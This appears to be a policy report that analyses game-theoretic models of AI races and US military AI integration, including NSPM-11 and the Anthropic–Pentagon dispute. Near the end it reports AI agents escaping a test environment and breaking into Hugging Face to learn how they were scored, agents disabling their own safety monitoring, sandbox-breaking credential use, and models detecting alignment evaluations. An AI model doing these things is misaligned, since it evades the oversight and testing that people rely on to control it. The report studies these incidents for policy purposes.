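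1. If the leader wins with safety *s*, the follower gets 1 − *e* with probability *s* and nothing otherwise. This is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
2. To win instead, the follower must make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its AI then succeeds with roughly that probability, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ.
3. Cutting precautions therefore pays if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

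The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the follower to undercut it. It therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, capped at 1, which is the formula Armstrong and colleagues give.

With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. Halving enmity to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety level to 0.6 and cuts the risk to 40 per cent. Doubling the gap instead would have the same effect.

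### Adding integration

This reference extends the paper's analysis by defining a team's score as its capability plus its integration strength, minus its safety. An integration strength of 0.4 then adds as much to the score as 0.4 of capability, and the leader's safety depends on its lead in capability and integration combined.

| Case (research gap 0.3) | Enmity | Combined gap | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
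| Equal integration | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Research leader stronger by 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 | 30% |
| Follower stronger by 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Follower stronger by 0.4 | 1 | 0.1, in the follower's favour | 90% |
| Follower stronger by 1 | 1 | 0.7, in the follower's favour | 30% |
| Equal integration | 0.5 | 0.3 | 40% |

In this model, integration improves safety when it widens the gap between competitors and reduces safety when it narrows that gap. Safety is lowest when the follower's advantage in integration exactly cancels the leader's advantage in research, which is quite plausible when the research lead is only about three months.

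Slow integration may also lower enmity. A government that expects the first good model to decide everything will see losing the research race as a catastrophe. If it expects the winner to need years to use the model well, it can hope to catch up, and losing will seem less serious. Suppose the follower's integration is stronger by 0.4 but enmity falls to 0.5. The risk is then 80 per cent, still above the original 70. If enmity falls to 0.25, the risk is 60 per cent. So slow integration can reduce the danger even in a close race, but only if it lowers enmity a great deal.

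Another assumption of the model is that each unit of safety lowers the score by a whole unit. Integration could change this, because soldiers may refuse to rely on a system they don't trust, as when an American captain delayed an AI update off Yemen. Assurance, meaning testing and other evidence that a system is reliable and controllable enough for its intended use, could then help a force to use its AI. If a unit of safety lowers the score by only half a unit, the leader can choose twice as much safety for the same loss of score, and the risk in the first case falls from 70 to 40 per cent. If safety doesn't lower the score at all, the leader chooses complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues find much the same when capability counts for more in the race than risk-taking.

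This may be the best theoretical reason to hope that competing over integration is safer than competing over research. But it holds only if commanders want the kind of safety that prevents disasters. For example, a commander who insists on a drone that doesn't crash may care much less about whether the enemy can steal its software.

### What rivals know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues also find that information can make a race more dangerous. The table shows results from their formulas for teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2.

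| What each team knows | Average disaster risk, two teams | Average disaster risk, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, teams that know they are almost level cut their precautions drastically. Teams that don't know their relative positions can't react to a close rival, so they all choose the same safety level, which is 1 with two teams and 0.4 with five. Integration is much harder to observe than research, since anyone can test a public AI system but outsiders can't test how well a foreign staff uses it. Under the model's assumptions, ignorance about integration could therefore make rivals a little safer. But real governments may respond to ignorance by assuming the worst, which the model doesn't account for.

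The table also shows more danger with five teams than with two. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, a larger share goes to speed when the same resources are spread over more firms, and in a large enough market, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

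### The proposals to pace the frontier

The teams in the 2013 model choose their level of safety only once, but real developers can change course, and in 2026 several of their leaders said they would like to slow down together. When asked at the World Economic Forum in January whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied, "I think so." Amodei of Anthropic agreed but thought an enforceable deal would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both in *Racing to Ruin*.

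In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing, which means holding back capability growth so that safety work can keep up. Amodei called for pacing in September, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon supported him. Critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of the leading companies.

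Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when self-interested firms would pace without any government making them do it. They write about firms but think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Two firms continually choose how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety work advances at a fixed speed, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the better firm's capability is ahead of it. The model has five quantities:

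- *g* is the speed of safety work, as a share of the firms' top speed.
- α is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability.
- β is the rate at which its profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows.
- λ is the hazard, or the rate at which disaster strikes while capability is ahead of safety. A disaster ends both firms' profits.
- *r* is the rate at which firms discount future profits.

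Suppose the firms start level with each other and with safety, and the hazard is constant. If both race, their profits grow at the rate α − β, but both face the hazard λ. If both pace, they advance only as fast as safety does. Their profits grow at the slower rate *g*(α − β), and there is no hazard. Racing therefore adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to growth and costs λ, so joint pacing pays at least as well as joint racing when

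λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1, *g* is one half and *r* is 3. The cutoff is then a hazard of 0.5, which means a 39 per cent chance of disaster in the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. At a hazard of 0.9, joint pacing is worth 0.40 per unit of initial profit and joint racing about 0.34, so both firms would be better off if both paced.

A firm can't get the 0.40 unless its rival slows down too. If the rival races whatever happens, a firm that drops to the speed of safety loses (1 − *g*)α in profit growth, which is 1 in this example. Between hazards of 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are therefore both stable, and which one happens depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Above 1, constant racing is no longer stable, because a leading firm gains by slowing for a while even if its rival keeps racing. Below 0.5, joint pacing is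 not stable, because either firm would do better by racing.

### What slow integration does to α and β

Fudenberg and Koh don't model integration, but slow integration would probably reduce both α and β, because a better model would help its owner less and harm the rival less. The table keeps *g* at one half, and its last three rows are this report's own illustrations.

| | α | β | Joint pacing pays from | Racing stays stable up to |
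|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper's example | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both effects halved | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Mainly α falls | 1.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Only β falls | 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

Halving both effects halves both cutoffs. A hazard of 0.9, at which either outcome was stable before, now rules out constant racing. If every use of AI pays off slowly, a firm loses little by waiting for safety.

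The other two rows cover cases where integration is slower in some areas than in others. Hacking may harm a rival within days while the wider economy takes years to adapt. This mainly lowers α and makes joint pacing more attractive. Armed forces may also integrate AI more slowly than civilian firms do, which mainly lowers β because AI would enrich each side before it threatens the other. The hazard needed for joint pacing then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, since with less rivalry both sides gain more by advancing together and lose more by slowing down. Slow military integration could therefore make the rivals less willing to pace even as it makes them less hostile.

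The firms in this model count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if the firms also counted the losses to society, as governments presumably would to some extent.

### A hidden lag before deployment

Developers test their models privately before release, so a rival sees only what a firm could do some time ago. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, *L*, between building a capability and deploying it. During that time, rivals cannot see the new capability, and it brings neither profit nor risk.

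The lag gives each firm a reason to cheat. A firm can race while its rival is still pacing, and the rival finds out only when the first faster model appears. By then the cheating firm has a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), so a longer lag makes cheating more rewarding. If the rival starts racing too, both advance at the same speed and the cheating firm keeps its lead until a disaster occurs.

The table applies the paper's formula to the same example, with a constant hazard.

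| Hazard | Longest lag at which joint pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

A lag of 0.61 is a little over half the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that when the hazard is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile, even a short period of secrecy ruins it.

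Slow integration can support pacing or undermine it, depending on whether the delay is visible to rivals. Suppose an army takes two years to put a model to use. If its rivals know from the start that it has the model, they have two years to respond, which makes the lead less valuable and leaves little to gain from cheating. If the army does all this work in secret, the same two years become a hidden lag, during which rivals cannot see its lead. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, such as staff of METR, a research group that tests frontier models. But an army is very unlikely to let its enemy's evaluators watch it connect a model to its targeting system.

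Openness reduces danger here, whereas it increased danger in the 2013 model. Teams in that model choose their precautions once, so they can use knowledge of a close rival only to cut corners. Here, firms choose repeatedly and can also use that knowledge to punish cheating, which makes a promise to pace themselves more credible.

Even then, faster information isn't always better. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops developing can never start again, so if it would learn very quickly that its rival had stopped, it has a reason to wait and stop second. Both firms also keep racing until disaster if each thinks its rival is quite likely to be the kind that never stops.

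### The capable laggard

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper, comes closest to modelling integration. Two states race to put a dangerous technology into use, and an attempt can fail because the technology doesn't work or because the armed forces have a poor plan for fitting it into operations. Each state's knowledge grows by chance over time. At any point, a state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version it understands better, or wait.

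The danger often comes from a state that is behind but still has a real chance of winning. To see why in a simplified case, suppose that such a state is sure to lose if it waits. Losing costs it *e*, and a disaster costs everyone 1. If the state acts now, it succeeds with probability *p*, causes a disaster with probability *d*, and otherwise still loses. Acting is better for it when *e*(*p* + *d*) is greater than *d*.

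When the chance of disaster is 10 per cent, a laggard with a 30 per cent chance of success will gamble if *e* is above 0.25, while one with a 5 per cent chance will gamble only if *e* is above 0.67. Good integration raises the chance of success, so a state with an inferior model and excellent armed forces may be the most tempted to gamble. The leader may then hurry too, to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

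A laggard that catches up in knowledge can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so a tie may be safer than a gap. The 2013 model has the opposite result. Stafford and colleagues find that a tie is safer only when enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable. Otherwise the laggard waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. The models differ because capability only raises a team's score in the 2013 model, whereas knowledge in the Stafford model also makes a given level of performance safer. Sharing knowledge about how to use AI safely could therefore help in the Stafford kind of race, even where sharing capability would hurt in the 2013 kind.

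But better safety can also make disaster more likely. In one example with low enmity, using the most powerful version carries a 21 per cent chance of disaster, and both states hold back from it. If research cuts that chance to 16 per cent, both use it at once. On the paper's numbers, the chance that the race ends in disaster then rises from about 4 to about 17 per cent. Further improvements reduce the risk, because both states are already using the most powerful version. Assurance that makes a system just good enough to field could therefore do more harm than leaving it obviously unfit for use.

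### Would a bigger catastrophe deter anyone?

In the pacing model, a high enough risk of disaster ends constant racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that racing would continue despite such a risk. If one side holds back, the other will deploy anyway, and everyone will suffer the same catastrophe if it goes wrong. Because that harm is the same whether a side goes first or second, it doesn't affect the choice. Each side considers only the prize for being first, so both race even when they expect to lose by deploying.

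The arithmetic is right if the rival is certain to go ahead and is just as likely to cause a catastrophe, but these are strong assumptions. A pause reduces the danger if the rival would copy it, or if the side that pauses would otherwise have deployed first and left the rival no time to make its system safer.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race or pause, and assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Unlike the 2013 model, it allows a catastrophe to be much worse than losing. In a simplified example, two equal states are in a winner-takes-all race, and a state that races alone always wins. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win later, which is worth 0.5 if a safe win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. If one breaks the pause, it has an 85 per cent chance of a safe win and a 15 per cent chance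 of catastrophe. Breaking the pause stops being worthwhile once a catastrophe is about 2.3 times as bad as a safe win is good.

Roussel and colleagues also find cases in which the leader pauses and only the laggard races, much as in the model of the capable laggard. So whether fear of catastrophe restrains a state depends heavily on whether it thinks its restraint would change anything. For a state that expects its rival to continue regardless, Tan proposes making the deployer legally liable for the harm, since liability falls on only one side and doesn't cancel out, though no court could easily impose it on a great power. Sharing the prize would also help.

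### How much would one company's restraint achieve?

In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but not to any limit on the speed of AI development. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three competing laboratories to examine what such an agreement would achieve. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

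| Policy | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Every laboratory spends a quarter of its computing on safety | – | 54% |
| Common limit on research | 69 months | 4% |

If one laboratory adopts the common limit alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less than if all of them adopted it. The accord doesn't slow the race in this model, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

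The 18 months and the 75 per cent are not forecasts. They come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under the group's proposal, outside assessors would estimate each company's risk and the government would cap it, which cuts the risk in the example to about 40 per cent. Gan also concludes that the contest to arrive first causes most of the pressure to race. This result is partly built into the model, which assumes how fast the laboratories race and then makes the contest just strong enough to explain that speed.

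Rivalry disappears from this model if every laboratory publishes its findings immediately. Nobody can then get ahead in research, so they all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Equality is safe here but was disastrous in the 2013 model, because a team there could still overtake an equal rival by dropping its precautions. With instant sharing, laboratories would compete mainly over integration. Gan doesn't address whether that competition would be safe, since the laboratories' payoffs leave out how customers use AI. In practice, laboratories also keep some research private, and anything they publish reaches foreign rivals too.

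### What people do in a simulated race

Formal models assume that players calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a simple race online. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more points. A game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won 100 points but risked losing everything, and the risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. The researchers set the maximum risk at 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

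They had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but found no significant difference. People's general taste for risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either.

The researchers then looked for other patterns among 338 participants, and the clearest was that people copied risky behaviour. When the players were level and a participant had just played Safe, an opponent's Unsafe move nearly doubled the odds that the participant would choose Unsafe next. The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the effect was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another.

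The rules may also explain part of that pattern. Only a winner or a tied player could lose everything, so a player with no hope of catching up earned 1.4 points more per round by choosing Unsafe and ran no risk. A country that loses an AI race, however, would still suffer from its own unsafe systems.

The copying is more relevant to integration. If it carries over to governments, a rival's careless deployment could do more damage than its research, because officials can see the deployment and may feel that they have to match it. Whether it carries over is very uncertain, since the players were online volunteers competing for points. Language models are no better as substitutes for officials. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same game and found that a model could recall the rules well and still lose track of the state of the race.

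### What the models leave out

Most of the formal models end with a single winner or a single disaster. Competition over integration is repeated, so a force that fields one AI model badly gets another chance with the next. This should make enmity lower than a winner-takes-all model implies, unless AI research speeds up so much that the first side to arrive wins everything.

The models also represent each rival as a single decision-maker, which the United States in 2026 was not. The Pentagon was removing Anthropic's products while the NSA was reportedly using one of them for hacking. A developer may choose a high level of safety and an armed force a low one for the same system, so a single value of *s* for "the United States" could be meaningless. A contest over integration may also make rivals more careful about faults in an AI system but less careful about mistakes in using it, or the reverse.

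Nobody has measured the quantities that determine the results, such as enmity, the hazard, and how much a better model adds to a country's power. Researchers could run an exercise to measure how much a stronger model improves a unit's performance, which bears on α. They could also survey officials about how bad they think it would be to come second. The hazard is much harder to estimate, because there have been no AI disasters of the kind these models describe.

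All these models also leave out small accidents. Every disaster in them is total, so nobody learns from one. Real armed forces have crashes, false alarms and mistaken strikes long before anything worse happens, and slow integration gives them more time to notice. Tan argues that even serious warnings would fail to stop a winner-takes-all race. Warnings could still matter in a slower contest if the forces involved investigate their accidents and their rivals hear about them.

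## Where are safety shortcuts taken, in the laboratory or in deployment?

An AI company can take safety shortcuts when it trains and tests a model, and an armed force can take them when it deploys the model. These shortcuts need different remedies because an auditor at the company won't see how a targeting staff uses the model, and a military test comes too late if the model has already done harm from inside the company.

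### The Pentagon's view of risk

Hegseth wrote in the Department of War's January 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean that a system pursues the goals its makers or users intend, but Hegseth didn't define the word, and elsewhere he uses "align" for agreement between policies. On either reading, officials had reason to think he would tolerate a faulty deployment more readily than a late one.

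His Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. He wanted to remove obstacles in areas including testing and certification. The danger depends on which rules the board waives. A second security review of software that another service has already certified mostly wastes time, but a trial with jammed radio links may be the only way to find a serious fault before an enemy does.

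The Pentagon also has fewer people to oversee such trials. In May 2025 Hegseth cut about half the staff of the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The cut left 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. Hegseth considered some of the office's work redundant.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of approved suppliers of frontier models on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry report that it did not expand its evaluation staff or facilities to match. If each supplier releases a major model every three months, testers would have 32 to assess each year instead of four, or one about every 11 days.

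The government has a serious case for adopting models quickly. Hegseth argued that commercial models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day", so a unit that waits for a long certification may end up with a less reliable model. Some of Anthropic's tests support him. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened test environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the environment in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. But only testing revealed this difference, and an army that had adopted Mythos 5 within 30 days of its June release would have used the worse-behaved model for months.

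Delay can also kill, as it did when American troops in Iraq waited years for vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs. This is a good reason to test quickly and to accept more risk in war than in peacetime, but a weaker reason to skip tests, because an unreliable system can also kill soldiers.

### A memorandum that orders both speed and assurance

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. He ordered them to make the most advanced models widely available "without delay" and to ensure that every AI system they adopt has four qualities. The table paraphrases the definition of each quality and adds an example of how testers might check it in a targeting system.

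| Quality | Definition | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Works as required, without failure, in given conditions | How often it identifies vehicles correctly in clear weather |
| Robustness | Keeps working in varied conditions, including unintended ones | The same test with smoke, decoys and jammed links |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour towards chosen goals | Whether it stops proposing a type of target after an officer rules it out |
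| Controllability | People can monitor it and correct it | How quickly staff notice a fault and stop the system |

In NSPM-11, Trump gave the agencies until 3 September to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, write a policy for governing AI in national security systems, and plan more computing capacity, including a range for testing AI. By 3 October they had to submit standard test methods and a joint assurance strategy, and speed up their purchasing of new models. NSPM-11 does not make faster purchasing conditional on the test methods.

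No revised directive on autonomous weapons seems to have appeared by early December, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon did issue rules for AI-assisted software development, which took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*), but it is unclear whether they are related to the memorandum. Agencies only have to publish test methods "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see some of them.

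Kane and Chaudhry call this approach "adopt now, build the necessary systems later". They object that Trump named no office responsible for assurance, directed no money to it, and required new models within a month. The criticism about money is fair, since the test range depends on whatever Congress provides, but the other two points need correcting. The 30-day target comes from Hegseth's strategy, not from the memorandum. Trump also named the officials who must write the test methods, including the director of the NSA, but he didn't name an office that must test each model before use and can reject it.

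Others disagree about how seriously to take the memorandum's safeguards. EPIC, a privacy group, dismisses the passages on civil liberties as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by two former officials, is more favourable. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. Michael Horowitz, who worked on Pentagon policy under President Biden, thinks the memorandum continues Biden's policy more than it changes it, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out.

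### Can assurance speed up integration?

Testing takes time, but an armed force may also lose time by fielding a system that its people won't use. Kane and Chaudhry argue that if nobody has identified how a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and work around it. The Navy captain who postponed an AI update near Yemen is one example.

Better evidence comes from outside AI. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug-safety warnings from prescribing software, often because the warnings were irrelevant. The hospitals had installed the software, but much of its advice had no effect.

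The US Air Force took more care with a system that takes over an F-16's controls and pulls up if the pilot is about to fly into the ground. Its engineers made it a priority not to interrupt normal flying, because pilots would switch off a system that kept getting in their way. It entered service in 2014, pilots came to accept it, and it has saved at least ten of them. But engineers had been testing early versions since the 1980s, which shows how long assurance can take.

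Suppose a headquarters can release a planning tool after one month with little testing or after four months with thorough testing. If 30 per cent of staff keep using the first version and 70 per cent would use the second, the tested version overtakes the first in total use a little over six months after the start. If a new model replaces the tool before then, the quick release produces more use. The percentages are invented, but the example shows why long tests are poorly suited to models that change every few months. The Pentagon could instead test the whole system thoroughly once, then run a shorter set of automatic checks on each replacement model.

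Users' distrust is only a partial safeguard, because it depends on users noticing that something is wrong. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft by mistake, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system had operated largely automatically and that its crews had been trained to trust it. Language models carry a similar risk, because they can present a mistaken target with exact coordinates and a fluent explanation. Kane and Chaudhry warn that operators may defer to them too readily.

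Competition over integration therefore gives armed forces a good reason to fix faults that annoy or endanger their own staff, but less reason to look for faults that staff don't see, such as a database that lists a school as a military site.

### The dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can also try to limit how an armed force uses its model. The Pentagon began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to the appeals court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In July 2025 Anthropic agreed to a contract worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes. In his strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services within 180 days, which ruled out the company's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

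| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February – 3 March | Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth labels the company a supply-chain risk and bars defence contractors from dealing with it |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocks the ban |
| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend a parallel Pentagon designation under a different law |
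| 27 August | Lin rules against the government in her case |
| 25 September | The Washington court upholds the parallel designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |

The rulings conflict partly because Hegseth used two laws and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Lin found the government's record of its reasons "slim" and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. The Washington majority found no retaliation and thought the designation reasonable. It cited Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting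 of Anthropic* (2026).

MeriTalk reported that after the first two rulings, Anthropic could work with other agencies but not the Pentagon, and defence contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work. In October, 17 former officials from both parties warned that the Washington ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision...*). The case was still open in November.

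Anthropic and the Pentagon were both arguing about reliability. Anthropic says AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, while Hegseth fears that a model will refuse to work when troops need it. Testers could measure both problems by giving a model realistic military tasks and counting its harmful mistakes and its refusals of lawful requests. These tests would not settle Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance, which is about rights and would apply even if the model worked perfectly.

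### Who can enforce a limit once a model is in use?

The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic keep supplying Claude for up to six months even as it banned other contractors from using it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic called this a contradiction. The demand suggests how much the Pentagon had come to depend on the model.

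*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) argues that a state that depends on a company's model gives that company power. The company can train the model to refuse some tasks, change its behaviour through an update, or threaten to withdraw it. Staff may also gradually stop asking for tasks the model refuses. Wei and Shu want the state to run its own software layer between the model and any decision, which would check the model's output, record who used it and require human approval before any action. The state could then switch to another company's model without losing its own rules. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper does not test it. The layer would keep authority with the state, but the state could still set bad limits or none.

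Trump's memorandum takes power away from suppliers more directly. Agencies must ensure no company can disable a military AI system, or significantly change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from losing a tool during a fight. But if a company finds a dangerous fault after its model is in service, it can warn the government but may still need permission to fix it. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

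A company can still refuse to sell, but one refusal has little effect when the Pentagon has eight suppliers on its classified networks, unless the others refuse too or no other model is good enough. The NSA's reported use of Mythos after the dispute began suggests that the best model for a particular job can be hard to give up.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But the defence secretary can rewrite it, and what it covers depends on what counts as a weapon. CSIS argues in *Defining Autonomy* that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. Otherwise, a strict rule for drones could leave the software that chooses their targets largely unregulated.

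The courts have not set a limit on military use either. Lin's ruling protected Anthropic from punishment but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). Congress could do more, because the Barrier Removal Board can't waive a law. Nguyen wants lawmakers to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, the revised weapons rules and the assurance requirements into law. A law would bind every supplier and every future defence secretary, although Horowitz reports concerns that parts of the administration might not feel bound by it.

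### Accidents inside the laboratories

In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a supposedly isolated cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). The July break-in happened before any armed force had used the agents, so no military test could have prevented it.

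It is less clear that haste caused the break-in. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". But even a careful company can misjudge what a new model can do. To show that haste mattered, investigators would need evidence that staff knew of the weakness or proposed a longer test, and that managers went ahead to save time.

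OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the rules OpenAI has adopted since. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also reviews each model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. It requires a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough.

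The September pause lasted 12 days, about an eighth of the three-month lead that the best public models had over open-weight ones. A company that expects to win by being first may see that as a serious delay, but 12 days make almost no difference to an armed force that needs two years to integrate a model. A government that believes integration decides the contest should therefore be more willing to let its laboratories pause.

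Faults can also pass from the laboratory into military use. On 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). The same behaviour on a military network would undermine the monitoring needed to control the agents. Tests before purchase might miss it, since a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in service. In 96 per cent of cases in a British government test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

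### Which policies reach which place?

| Policy | In the laboratory | In military use |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits of AI companies | Can cover training, testing and security | Miss the force's own data, staff and procedures |
| Pauses and limits on training | Slow or stop risky new work | Do nothing about models already in service |
| Government review before release | Comes after most training and internal testing | Can find faults in the model, but not in the system around it |
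| Military test standards | Come too late for accidents during training | Can cover the whole system, if agencies test it before use |
| Contract terms | Can require evidence about how the company works | Can decide who may limit, change or withdraw a model |

Audits of American developers are about to expand. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the six companies in the White House accord have until 31 December 2026 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start before those standards exist. An Illinois law will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

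According to the Arms Control Association, government review before release is still voluntary, and the NSA decides which models are advanced enough to qualify. Review at that stage comes too late to prevent an accident caused by a model that escapes during training.

European law could miss safety shortcuts in both the laboratory and deployment. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption also covers laboratory testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

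NSPM-11 affects the laboratories in one respect, by requiring agencies to offer AI companies help in protecting their models, for example by sharing intelligence about threats and vetting staff. This help is mainly meant to stop outsiders from stealing or distilling a model. It might improve a company's security generally, but Trump set no requirement for containing the company's own agents.

In military use, the largest gap is in testing the whole system. Even if a model passes every test and its developer passes an audit, an armed force could still connect the model to an out-of-date list of targets, as may have happened before the strike on Minab. To find that kind of fault, testers need the real databases and the staff who will use them, working at wartime speed.

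Contract terms could link the laboratory and deployment. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring expect agencies to turn the memorandum's policies, including those on assurance, into requirements for suppliers (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). The Pentagon could ask each supplier for its safety case, its record of laboratory accidents and prompt notice of new ones. OpenAI already writes safety cases, so the request need not add much delay. The Pentagon would have to be willing to turn down a model with a weak safety case, which is easier now that it has eight suppliers.
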